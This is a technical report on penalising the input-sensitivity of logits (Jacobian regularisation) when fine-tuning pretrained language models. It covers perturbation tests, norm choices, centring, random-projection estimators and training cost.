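# Input-Gradient Regularisation of Logits in Pretrained Language Models

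## Pretrained language models, small input changes and the Jacobian

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of a particular task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. Input-gradient regularisation of logits adds a term to the loss during fine-tuning. The term grows with how quickly the model's raw output scores, the logits, change as its numerical inputs change, so training favours models whose answers are stable under small input changes. This stability matters because a fine-tuned model may classify nine in ten reviews correctly and still fail on most of them once someone replaces a few words with near-synonyms.

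### From a sentence to logits

A program called a tokeniser cuts a review such as "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that follows text through language models, puts typical vocabularies at tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries, and the average English token at about four characters. At this stage each token is only an integer, its place in the vocabulary. Token 5,013 is no closer in meaning to token 5,012 than to any other, so there is no such thing as a "slightly different" token.

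The embedding layer replaces each integer with a vector of d real numbers, the token's embedding, from a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The model also needs information about word order, so the pseudocode for a GPT-style model in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) adds a second vector for each token's position. BERT, an early Google model that much of the evidence comes from, adds a third that marks which of two text spans the token belongs to. In the base version of BERT, d is 768, so a twenty-token review becomes 15,360 real numbers. These numbers are the input x, and this report considers small changes to them.

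The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers, a dozen in small models and around a hundred in some of the largest. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position draws information from other positions (only earlier ones in GPT-style models), and a feed-forward step that transforms each position separately. The layers change the contents of the vectors and leave their number and length alone. At the end, a linear map turns a final vector into logits z. A text generator produces one logit per vocabulary token at every position. A classifier needs only one per class and usually reads them from a single place: a special first token in BERT, the last token in GPT-style models. Softmax converts logits into probabilities:

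p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding the same number to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged. The margin, which is the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, determines whether the answer is correct.

Fine-tuning keeps the tokeniser and most of the architecture but changes the weights. In *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jukić and Šnajder (2025) placed a new linear map on top of the final layer and trained the whole model on at most 10,000 examples per task. For models of about seven billion parameters, they used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. Both approaches change the function from embeddings to logits, and therefore its sensitivity to small input changes. The ordinary task loss has no term that penalises high sensitivity.

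### Four kinds of disturbance

"Robustness" in this literature covers at least four different tests, and they differ in how closely they resemble anything that happens to real text.

Random noise on embeddings is the mildest input change. Jukić and Šnajder add Gaussian noise, scaled by a factor δ, to every token embedding and measure how accuracy falls as δ increases. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) uses two tests, one that adds independent noise to each token and one that shifts the whole sequence along one shared random direction.

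Worst-case noise on embeddings has the same limit on its length, but its direction is the one that does the most harm. Finding that direction exactly is intractable for a neural network, so Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, approximated it with one gradient step. They computed the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to the embeddings, then moved the embeddings a fixed distance against it. The shifted embedding corresponds to no word, and an attacker who can only enter text presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. They therefore proposed training on such noise to stabilise a classifier and said it was not meant as a defence against attackers.

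Corrupted tokens are closer to ordinary use. Jukić and Šnajder replace 5 to 20 per cent of tokens with a marker for "unknown". *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six corruptions on 300 Wikipedia passages and measured the damage by negative log-likelihood, the model's average surprise per token. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the clean figure was 3.92. At a rate of 5 per cent, synonyms raised it to 4.21, random token swaps to 4.81 and keyboard typos to 5.91. The rates are not quite comparable, because the typo rate counts characters. Changing 5 per cent of characters affects far more than 5 per cent of words, and a misspelt word often splits into different tokens. At 30 per cent, random swaps did more damage than typos, with figures of 8.57 and 7.19.

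In the harshest test, an attacker chooses the words. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack with access only to the model's output scores. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the prediction. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to fifty near-synonyms and discards any that have the wrong part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much, as scored by a separate model. If a remaining candidate changes the prediction, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the model's confidence and moves on to the next word. The altered text is meant to read naturally, keep its meaning and still get the same label from a person.

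Fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on IMDb film reviews fell from 90.9 to 13.6 per cent when the attack changed about 6 per cent of the words. On the AG News topic task it fell from 94.2 to 12.5 per cent, but the attack changed 22 per cent of the words and the similarity score averaged only 0.57, compared with 0.86 for IMDb. Some of the drop on AG News may therefore reflect real changes of meaning.

Only the two kinds of embedding noise can be made arbitrarily small. A token swap replaces one row of the embedding table with another, so the size of the change depends on the distance between those rows. A typo can change the number of tokens, which gives the old and new inputs different dimensions. A penalty on derivatives controls the response to very small changes, so any benefit against corrupted or substituted words has to be shown by experiment.

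Chan and colleagues found that gradients give useful but rough information about the effect of word swaps. They took random positions in a text, used the gradient to shortlist fifty damaging replacements for each, tried them all and kept the most damaging. At the 30 per cent replacement rate, this raised GPT-2's negative log-likelihood to 11.03, compared with 8.52 for random replacements at the same positions. The attack did more damage than random replacement in all six GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models they tested. But most of its strength came from trying the candidates, since using the gradient alone to choose each replacement raised the figure only to 8.91. The gradient alone probably did poorly because the distance between two tokens is too large for a linear estimate to be accurate.

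### The logit Jacobian and its size

Write f for the function that takes the embeddings x to the logits. The logit Jacobian J is the table of its partial derivatives, with one row per logit and one column per input coordinate:

J_ci = ∂f_c / ∂x_i

For the twenty-token review and two classes it has 2 rows and 15,360 columns. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, a study of image models, start from the first-order expansion for a small change ε:

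f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + Jε

The neglected remainder shrinks with the square of ε, so for small enough changes J alone governs how far the logits move.

A toy case makes this concrete. Let there be two classes and an input of just two numbers, with

J = [[3, 0], [−1, 2]]

The first row means that the first logit rises three times as fast as the first input and does not change with the second. Changing the input by ε = (0.1, −0.1) moves the first logit by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and the second by −1 × 0.1 + 2 × (−0.1) = −0.3, so the gap between them shifts by 0.6 in favour of class one. The opposite change, (−0.1, 0.1), shifts the gap by 0.6 towards class two, which overturns a correct prediction of class one if its margin was below 0.6.

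There are two common ways to sum up the size of such a matrix in one number. The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here ‖J‖²_F = 9 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 14, so ‖J‖_F ≈ 3.74. The spectral norm ‖J‖₂ is the largest factor by which J can stretch any vector. In the example it is about 3.26, which J attains for changes along the direction (0.96, −0.29); the change (0.1, −0.1) gets a factor of exactly 3. The two norms bound each other:

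‖J‖₂ ≤ ‖J‖_F ≤ √r ‖J‖₂

Here r is the rank of J, the number of linearly independent rows. In the example r = 2, and the inequalities become 3.26 ≤ 3.74 ≤ 4.61. A classifier's rank cannot exceed its number of classes, so with two classes the Frobenius norm overstates the worst stretch by at most 41 per cent. The bound is looser for a text generator. Its thousands of logits at one position are all computed from a single vector of length d, so the rank is at most d. With d = 768, the two norms can differ by a factor of nearly 28.

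The two norms measure the effects of different kinds of embedding noise. To first order, worst-case noise of length δ moves the logits by δ‖J‖₂. Random noise of the same length, spread evenly over all directions of an n-dimensional input, moves them by a root-mean-square distance of δ‖J‖_F/√n. The difference is slight when n = 2: for δ = 0.141, the length of the change above, the toy model's logits move by 0.46 in the worst case and 0.37 under random noise. With two logits and 15,360 input coordinates, noise in the worst direction moves the logits at least 87 times as far as typical random noise. Miyato and colleagues noted that an average noise vector in high dimensions is nearly orthogonal to the gradient, which explains the gap. Stability under random noise is therefore weak evidence that a model is stable under worst-case noise.

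Both norms describe the model at a single input, whereas the Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of output change to input change over the function's whole domain. L is never smaller than the spectral norm of J at any point. Computing L exactly for a neural network is NP-hard and, in practice, infeasible for large models, so training methods instead make J small at the training examples.

### The penalty

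Hoffman and colleagues add the squared Frobenius norm to whatever loss the task already uses:

training objective = task loss + (λ/2)‖J‖²_F

The second term is an average over the examples in each training batch. The penalty weight λ sets the importance of stability relative to fit, and the factor ½ is a convention. With λ = 0.01, the value Hoffman and colleagues chose for handwritten digits, the toy matrix would add 0.07 to the loss. One could differentiate the probabilities or the loss instead of the logits. Implementations usually estimate the norm from random projections rather than computing all of J.

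The Frobenius norm is convenient because a sum of squares is easy to estimate and differentiate, but it does not single out the worst direction. Training could lower the toy matrix's Frobenius norm from 3.74 to 3.3 by weakening only the direction that already mattered less, which would leave the spectral norm, and so the worst case, at 3.26. The worst case is guaranteed to improve only once ‖J‖_F drops below 3.26.

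For a linear model, J is the weight matrix, and the penalty reduces to weight decay, the standard practice of penalising large weights. In deep networks the two penalties differ. On handwritten digits, Hoffman and colleagues measured an average ‖J‖_F of 32.9 without regularisation, 4.6 with weight decay and 1.1 with the Jacobian penalty, while test accuracy stayed between 98.9 and 99.2 per cent.

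Unlike pixel values, a language model's input embeddings are learned, so training can shrink the penalty without changing the logits. If training makes every embedding ten times longer and the next layer divides by ten, the logits for every sentence stay the same, but J becomes ten times smaller and the penalty a hundred times smaller. Miyato and colleagues saw the same problem with their fixed-length noise, which long embeddings would make insignificant, and prevented it by normalising the embeddings. Freezing the embedding table during fine-tuning would also prevent it.

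### A short history

The idea goes back to Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun, who in the early 1990s penalised the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They called the method double backpropagation because, as *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) explains, the forward and backward passes together act as one network of twice the depth, and training backpropagates through all of it. Drucker and LeCun had to derive the gradients by hand and kept to very small networks. By around 2017, software could compute the derivatives automatically, and several groups rediscovered the idea, mostly for image models. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) list these groups in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* and count themselves among them. In a precursor for text, *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016) penalised the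 gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden layer of a small convolutional network. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) applied a Jacobian penalty to BERT's class probabilities in *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness*, mainly as a baseline for their own methods. Jukić and Šnajder (first version April 2024, journal version March 2025) tested the logit Jacobian penalty on models up to the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, again as a baseline, this time for a method that also smooths the hidden layers. They wrote that nobody had yet used such regularisation on language, which overlooks the work of 2016 and 2020.

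## Which output to differentiate: logits, probabilities or loss

A training term can penalise the sensitivity of the logits, the probabilities or the loss to the input. All three penalties contain the logit Jacobian J. The probability and loss penalties also multiply J by a factor that depends on the model's predictions, and this factor determines which training examples the penalty affects.

### One matrix, three penalties

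The usual task loss is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct class. Let p be the vector of predicted probabilities and y the one-hot label, a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. If c is the correct class, the loss is

L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Its derivative with respect to logit z_k is p_k − y_k. The chain rule carries this back to the input:

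∇L = Jᵀ(p − y)

Double backpropagation penalises the squared length of this vector. Varga and colleagues showed that the penalty therefore measures J along a single direction in logit space, determined by the model's current errors. RobustVLA, a training method for robot-control models, uses a closely related log-probability penalty.

Softmax has derivatives of its own. Raising z_i raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_k at the rate p_i p_k. These rates form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Jacobian of the probabilities is then

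∂p/∂x = (diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

The toy matrix is again J = [[3, 0], [−1, 2]], with class 1 correct and p = (0.5, 0.5). Since p − y = (−0.5, 0.5), the loss gradient is −0.5 × (3, 0) + 0.5 × (−1, 2) = (−2, 1), with squared length 5. The probability Jacobian is [[1, −0.5], [−1, 0.5]], whose squared entries sum to 2.5. Adding a constant to the first logit can change p to (0.9, 0.1) without changing J. The loss gradient then shrinks to (−0.4, 0.2) and the probability Jacobian to [[0.36, −0.18], [−0.36, 0.18]].

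| Predicted p, class 1 correct | Squared loss gradient | Squared probability Jacobian | Squared logit Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 2.5 | 14 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.324 | 14 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.002 | 0.004 | 14 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 16.2 | 0.324 | 14 |

*On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula for two classes. If g₁ and g₂ are the rows of J, the squared norm of the loss gradient is (1 − p_c)²‖g₁ − g₂‖². The same steps give 2p_c²(1 − p_c)²‖g₁ − g₂‖² for the probability Jacobian.

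### The effect of confidence

The loss and probability penalties nearly vanish once the model is confident and correct. A fine-tuned classifier is likely to reach that state on most of its training examples, so late in training the loss penalty acts mainly on examples the model still misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. The two penalties differ on confident mistakes, where the loss gradient is largest but the probability Jacobian is as small as on confident correct predictions, because softmax is flat at both extremes.

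The logit penalty does not fade as the model becomes confident, since its formula contains neither the predicted probabilities p nor the label y. It keeps making the logits less sensitive to the input, even around examples where the task loss is already low. Unlike the loss penalty, the logit and probability penalties need no labels, so developers could apply either one to unlabelled text from the domain where they plan to use the model.

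Researchers disagree about whether fading is a fault. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) defends it on the ground that only points near the decision boundary need a small gradient. Varga and colleagues treat it as a practical difficulty, because the penalty weight must be set so that the term vanishes neither too quickly nor too slowly. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add that the loss gradient on a confident example is so close to zero that random noise from training can swamp it.

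Penalising confident examples less, as the loss gradient does, is justified only if they lie far from the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance to the boundary is the logit margin divided by ‖g₁ − g₂‖, where g₁ and g₂ are the input gradients of the two logits, so steep logits can produce high confidence very close to the boundary. Consider two examples at the same distance, one with probability 0.9 for the correct class and the other with 0.99. Their margins are about 2.2 and 4.6. A perturbation of the same size flips both predictions, yet the squared loss gradient is 23 times smaller for the more confident example. For that example, ‖g₁ − g₂‖², which the logit penalty includes, is 4.4 times larger.

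Training can lower the loss penalty by making the logits steeper. Guo and colleagues calculated that this happens once the margin exceeds 1.28, a probability of about 78 per cent. If the toy model's logits double at p = (0.9, 0.1), the squared loss gradient falls from 0.2 to 0.012, while the squared logit Jacobian rises from 14 to 56. Shrinking all the logits has the opposite effect and lowers the logit penalty without changing any answer. Guo and colleagues found that almost all their training images had margins below 1.28. But the average margin they report for one network, about 0.001, would make it almost undecided on a typical image. A confident classifier's margins would be well above 1.28.

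The choice of output also determines how much each token contributes to the penalty. Row k of the probability Jacobian is p_k times the difference between g_k and the probability-weighted average of all the g_j, so a token with almost no chance of appearing contributes almost nothing. The logit penalty instead weights every token equally. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and gradients of similar norm, the ten most likely tokens would account for only 0.02 per cent of it. Most of the penalty would then go towards making the logits of very unlikely tokens less sensitive to the input.

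### A penalty on shifts that change nothing

Softmax ignores any amount added equally to all logits, so the logits contain a component that has no effect on predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the gradients of the individual logits arbitrarily, while leaving the loss and its gradient unchanged.

In the toy example, subtracting x₁ + x₂ from both logits turns J into [[2, −1], [−2, 1]] and reduces the penalty from 14 to 10. Adding 10x₁ to both raises it to 254. The three models give identical probabilities for every input, so they are equally robust. The squared norm splits into a part that matters for the prediction and a part that does not:

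‖J‖²_F = 2‖mean row‖² + ½‖row difference‖²

The mean row is (1, 1) and the row difference is (4, −2), which gives 4 + 10 = 14. Guo and colleagues use the same split in a proof, written with the sum of the rows instead of their mean. For K classes with mean row ḡ it becomes

‖J‖²_F = K‖ḡ‖² + Σ_k ‖g_k − ḡ‖²

The loss and probability penalties do not have this flaw because they depend only on differences between rows. Divergence-based penalties, which compare the predicted probabilities for clean and perturbed inputs, do not have it either.

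Common shifts do occur in trained networks. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), which reconstructs images from a classifier's logits, points out that training does not push the network to tie such shifts to image features. Even so, changing an image's brightness produced such a shift in a classifier trained for robustness. Srinivas and Fleuret interpret the exponentials of the logits as unnormalised joint densities of input and class. Under this interpretation, a common shift changes how typical the input is under the model without changing its class probabilities.

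The output layer of a language model is a source of common shifts. Each token's logit is the dot product of the final hidden vector h and that token's row in the output layer, called its output embedding, so the mean logit is μ · h, where μ is the mean output embedding. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) reports that output embeddings tend to share a displacement away from the origin, which earlier work traced to the Adam optimiser. If μ is large, the wasted part of the penalty could be substantial in a generator, where the factor K is the vocabulary size, although the mean logit's sensitivity to small input changes also depends on how h responds to them.

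### Centring the logits

One remedy is to subtract the mean logit from every logit before differentiating. This removes the term K‖ḡ‖² and leaves the rest of the penalty intact. In the toy example, the penalty is then 10 however large the common shift is. A generator has a separate softmax at each position, so each position needs its own mean.

The same remedy exists in the literature under another name. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proposed a cross-Lipschitz penalty, which averages the squared difference between the gradients of every pair of outputs:

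Ω = (1/K²) Σ_l Σ_m ‖g_l − g_m‖²

They noted that adding one function to all outputs leaves both this penalty and the loss unchanged. Expanding the squares gives Σ_l Σ_m ‖g_l − g_m‖² = 2K Σ_k ‖g_k − ḡ‖², so Ω equals 2/K times the squared Frobenius norm of the centred Jacobian. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) counts better scaling to many classes as an advantage of the plain Jacobian penalty. The identity answers this objection to the pairwise penalty because it reduces the number of terms from K² to K.

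Whether centring improves robustness in practice is less clear. Guo and colleagues trained small networks to tell a handwritten 7 from a 1, then fine-tuned them with either the plain or the cross-Lipschitz penalty. Averaged over ten runs, the two penalties gave similar robustness to four pixel-altering attacks in almost all cases. They also gave similar robustness with all ten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

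A likely reason is that the plain penalty can remove the common part by itself. If the output layer is linear and free to change, subtracting the mean row from each row of its weights lowers the penalty and leaves every prediction unchanged, so a solution that still has a common part cannot be a global minimum of the training objective. Guo and colleagues proved this for two classes when only the last layer trains. The argument also holds for full fine-tuning, because the subtraction does not change the other layers.

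Fine-tuning may stop well short of a global minimum, however, and in some language models training cannot simply centre the output weights to remove the part common to all logits. Many models use one table for both the input embeddings and the output layer, so centring the output weights would also change the inputs. LoRA may leave the output layer frozen. Training can then reduce the common part only by changing earlier layers, which also produce the differences between logits. Explicit centring seems most worth testing in these cases.

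Work on language models for other purposes shows that centring itself is harmless. Stollenwerk and colleagues centre the output embeddings after every training step to keep logits from growing out of control. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, shift the output weights before storing them at low precision. For models with an ordinary linear output layer, the shifted weights reproduced the original predictions almost exactly. Among shifts by a multiple of the mean row, subtracting the whole mean row gives the weights the smallest Frobenius norm, by the same algebra as above. One of their models, Gemma 4, limits the size of its logits with a tanh function, so shifting its weights requires a correction. Subtracting the mean from the final logits, after the tanh, avoids this. Neither group measured robustness to input changes.

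Centring would be a mistake when each logit feeds its own decision instead of a shared softmax, as in a classifier that can assign several labels to one text. *ROAD* (2026), a method for training one-step image generators, uses such a critic, with separate logits for different positions and levels. An older penalty in this field uses the gradient of the average logit, which is the mean row of the logit Jacobian, and ignores the differences between rows that centring would keep. That penalty is zero when the individual gradients cancel, even if the separate logits are very sensitive to the input. *ROAD* therefore penalises the full logit Jacobian.

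### The 2017 comparison of variants

Varga and colleagues compared several of these options on small image networks. They measured accuracy on clean images, so the results say nothing direct about robustness or about text. Apart from the probability Jacobian, each variant reduces J to a single number in a different way, as the toy example shows:

| Variant | Quantity penalised | Toy value, class 1 correct |
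|---|---|---|
| Full logit Jacobian | Sum of all squared entries of J | 14 |
| Random projection | Squared gradient of a randomly weighted sum of logits | 14 on average |
| Random one-hot projection | Squared length of one random row, times the number of classes | 18 or 10, 14 on average |
| True-label projection | Squared length of the correct class's row | 9 |
| Double backpropagation | Squared length of Jᵀ(p − y) | 5 at p = (0.5, 0.5), 0.2 at (0.9, 0.1) |
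| Probability Jacobian | Sum of its squared entries | 2.5 at p = (0.5, 0.5), 0.324 at (0.9, 0.1) |

The two random variants estimate the full logit penalty, up to a constant factor in some versions. The true-label projection is a different quantity and is more affected by common shifts. Subtracting 3x₁ from both toy logits reduces it to zero without changing any predictions, whereas no common shift can reduce the full penalty below 10. Varga and colleagues report that the true-label projection was slightly less accurate than the random projection and that the random one-hot projection was also less accurate, but they give no figures for either.

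They preferred logits to probabilities because softmax weakens the gradients that reach the model's weights. The measured advantage was small. With 2,000 handwritten digits as training data, accuracy averaged 97.79 per cent for the random projection, 97.76 for the full logit Jacobian and 97.63 for the probability Jacobian. Only the gap between the random projection and the probability Jacobian was statistically significant.

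Whether double backpropagation or the random projection gave higher accuracy depended on the data. On the 2,000 digits, double backpropagation reached 97.89 per cent and the random projection 97.79, against 97.39 with neither penalty. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the random projection reached 59.24 per cent and double backpropagation 57.45, against 55.63 with neither. On the full CIFAR-10 training set with data augmentation, double backpropagation reached 94.14 per cent and the random projection 93.74, each at the best of seven penalty weights, against 93.71 with neither. The results on the full training set come from single runs, so those differences may be due to chance.

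The best penalty weights are consistent with the confidence effect. On the digits, the best weight was 50 for double backpropagation and 0.03 for the random projection. Double backpropagation is expected to need a larger weight because its penalty term shrinks as the model fits its training data. When Varga and colleagues added a penalty on overconfident predictions, the best weight for double backpropagation fell to 10 and accuracy rose to 98.07 per cent. Less confident predictions leave a larger loss gradient, so a smaller weight would be enough.

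## Computing the penalty during fine-tuning

Computing the exact squared Frobenius norm of J takes one extra backward pass per row. A two-class review classifier needs two extra passes, while a generator with a 50,000-token vocabulary needs 50,000 at every position. Training code usually avoids this by differentiating one random combination of the logits, with new random coefficients at every step.

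### One training step

```
e = embedding_table[tokens]            # sentences × tokens × d
z = rest_of_model(e)                   # logits
v = standard_normal(shape of z)
g = gradient of sum(v * z) with respect to e, keeping the graph
penalty = sum of g² over real tokens and coordinates,
          averaged over sentences
loss = cross_entropy(z, labels) + (λ/2) * penalty
backpropagate loss, update weights
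```

Because v·z is a single number, one backward pass computes its gradient with respect to all the input embeddings. This gradient is Jᵀv, a randomly weighted sum of the rows of J. One sentence's logits do not depend on another sentence's embeddings, so differentiating the sum of v·z over the batch still gives each sentence its own gradient.

"Keeping the graph" means the software records the operations of this first backward pass so the last line can differentiate through them. Without that record, the penalty would be treated as a constant and have no effect on the weights. Varga and colleagues needed only two TensorFlow statements to compute and square the gradient. To penalise centred logits instead, one subtracts the mean of v from each of its entries, which is equivalent to subtracting the mean logit from z.

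Differentiating twice may cause problems in networks built from ReLU units, whose output is zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones. In a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs, J is constant within each linear region and jumps when a unit switches on or off. Varga and colleagues noted that the penalty then gives the biases no gradient and is discontinuous in the weights, but they saw no training problems that they could trace to this. Transformers also contain softmax and normalisation steps, which are smooth, so even a transformer with ReLU units passes some of the penalty's gradient to its biases.

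### Why a random projection works

The squared length of Jᵀv is

‖Jᵀv‖² = vᵀJJᵀv = Σ_a Σ_b v_a v_b (JJᵀ)_ab

If the entries of v are independent standard normal numbers, the product v_a v_b averages 1 when a = b and 0 otherwise. Only the diagonal of JJᵀ survives the averaging:

E‖Jᵀv‖² = Σ_a (JJᵀ)_aa = ‖J‖²_F

The estimate is therefore unbiased. Its gradient with respect to the weights is also unbiased, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The proof relies only on E[vvᵀ] being the identity matrix, so v can follow any other distribution with this property.

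Hoffman and colleagues draw a random v and divide it by its length to get a unit vector. The squares of its C entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/C, and the squared length of Jᵀv must be multiplied by C to give the estimate. In the toy example, J = [[3, 0], [−1, 2]] and C = 2. The unit vector (0.6, 0.8) gives Jᵀv = (1, 1.6), with squared length 3.56 and an estimate of 7.12. The perpendicular vector (0.8, −0.6) gives (3, −1.2), with squared length 10.44 and an estimate of 20.88. The mean of the two estimates is 14, the exact value.

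In the paper by Hoffman and colleagues, the pseudocode is safer to copy than the formula for a finite number of random vectors, which omits the factor C. The pseudocode and the expression for the expected value both include it. Omitting C makes the penalty too small by a factor of 2 for two classes and 50,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000. Multiplying λ by C corrects this exactly, but a λ tuned with one version is wrong for the other.

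### How noisy one projection is

Let μ₁, μ₂, … be the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, which are the squares of the factors by which J stretches its principal directions. Rotating a Gaussian vector leaves its distribution unchanged, so the estimate has the same distribution as Σ_k μ_k u_k² with independent standard normal u_k. Each u_k² has variance E[u⁴] − 1 = 3 − 1 = 2. Hence

Var‖Jᵀv‖² = 2 Σ_k μ_k² = 2‖JJᵀ‖²_F

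The mean is Σ_k μ_k. Since no eigenvalue is negative, Σ_k μ_k² is at most (Σ_k μ_k)², and the standard deviation is at most √2 times the mean, however many logits there are. The estimate is noisiest when J has rank one. If r eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the relative standard deviation falls to √(2/r). Averaging p independent projections divides the relative standard deviation by √p.

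For unit vectors, Hoffman and colleagues derived a tighter bound on the relative variance, 2(C − 1)/(C + 2). The advantage is large for two or three classes and disappears as C grows. The random one-hot projection, which picks a single logit, can give a very inaccurate estimate when a few logits account for most of J.

| Random vector | Standard deviation in the toy example (true value 14) | Worst relative standard deviation, 3 classes | Worst relative standard deviation, 50,000 logits |
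|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 15.7 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Unit vector, with factor C | 5.1 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| One random logit, with factor C | 4.0 | 1.41 | 224 |

One example is a three-class classifier that decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In a batch of 32 sentences with similar Jacobian norms, the worst relative error with unit vectors drops to 0.89/√32, or about 16 per cent. Exact computation is also practical, since it takes only three passes. Centred logits need only two, because the rows of their Jacobian sum to zero.

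With two classes, setting v = (1, −1)/√2 gives the exact value of the centred penalty, so no random numbers are needed. In the toy example, this value is 10. Six of the eight language tasks that Jukić and Šnajder used have two classes.

A generator with 50,000 logits at each of 20 positions has a million outputs. Computing the exact norm would take up to a million backward passes per sentence. An estimate from one random vector v with a million entries takes one pass, and its relative standard deviation is still at most 1.41. If 100 eigenvalues of JJᵀ were equally large and the rest negligible, the relative standard deviation would be 0.14. The entries of v must be independent across positions, because reusing the same 50,000 numbers at every position would estimate the squared norm of the sum of the positions' Jacobians, in which opposite sensitivities cancel.

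The √2 limit applies to the value of the penalty but not to its gradient with respect to the weights, which is also noisy, so the evidence that one projection is enough has to come from training runs. Hoffman and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits in batches of 100 and compared one projection, three projections and the exact norm. Test accuracy and the final size of J were almost the same in all three cases.

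### Sentence length, padding and square roots

Summing g² over all tokens estimates ‖J‖²_F for the whole sentence. Dividing that sum by the number of tokens makes the penalty for a 200-token review a tenth of that for a 20-token review with the same ‖J‖_F. The sum suits noise of typical size δ on every embedding coordinate, as in Jukić and Šnajder's test, because to first order this noise moves the logits by a root-mean-square distance of δ‖J‖_F whatever the sentence's length. The average suits noise of fixed total norm, which spreads more thinly over a longer sentence.

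Sentences in a batch differ in length, so the software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens and masks these in the attention step. If a classifier reads its logits from a real token, the gradient at the padding is zero, so including the padding in the sum doesn't change the penalty. But dividing by the padded length is a problem, because it makes a sentence's penalty depend on the longest sentence in its batch. A generator also produces logits at the padding positions, and these depend on the padding embeddings, so v should be zero there.

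Jukić and Šnajder take the square root of the estimate and penalise ‖J‖_F instead of its square. The root of an unbiased estimate is biased downwards. In the toy example, the two unit vectors give roots of 2.67 and 4.57, which average 3.62, while the true norm is 3.74. With a single Gaussian vector, the downward bias is at most about 20 per cent, and it is largest when J has rank one.

The choice between ‖J‖_F and its square matters more for how strongly the penalty acts on each example. The gradient of ‖J‖²_F is 2‖J‖_F times the gradient of ‖J‖_F, so the squared penalty acts most strongly on examples where ‖J‖_F is large and weakens as J shrinks. The unsquared penalty lacks this factor, so it stays strong even when J is small. Summing unsquared norms over tokens also gives a different result from taking the norm of the whole J. If each of twenty tokens has a Jacobian of norm 1, the sum is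 20, but the norm of J is only √20, or about 4.5. Jukić and Šnajder use such a sum, so their penalty weights do not carry over to the squared norm.

### The cost of a step

For a linear layer, an ordinary training step takes three matrix multiplications, one for the output and two for the gradients of the layer's weights and input. Each projection adds three more, one to backpropagate v towards the embeddings and two to differentiate through that pass. By this count, a step with p projections takes 1 + p times as much computation as an ordinary step, so a single projection doubles the computation and the exact norm of C logits multiplies it by 1 + C. Memory use also rises, because the software must store intermediate results from the first backward pass.

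Training times measured on image networks do not exceed this estimate. With one projection, Hoffman and colleagues found that training took about 1.3 times as long for a small digit classifier, and up to about twice as long for ResNet-18, a standard image network with eighteen layers. The small network probably spends much of each step on fixed overheads that the penalty does not increase. They also derived a formula for the penalty's exact gradient that needs no random vectors, but it covers only fully connected networks, so it does not apply to transformers as it stands.

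Attention can add further overhead. Current libraries compute it with fused kernels, GPU programs that combine several operations and avoid storing the full table of attention weights between tokens. According to its documentation, PyTorch's widely used attention function, *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, chooses automatically between such kernels and a plain "math" implementation. The documentation does not cover second derivatives, but *FlashBoB* (2026), which presents a fused kernel for the second backward pass, reports that none of PyTorch's accelerated implementations supports this pass.

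In practice, training stops with an error. In the PyTorch forum thread *2nd derivative for attn is not working*, a user reports that code for a transformer whose loss included a gradient ran under version 1.13.0 but failed under 2.1.0. The thread *RuntimeError* records a similar failure with the FlashAttention kernel. Users in both threads got around the problem by writing attention out in ordinary matrix operations. A simpler remedy is to select the math implementation with PyTorch's documented `sdpa_kernel` setting.

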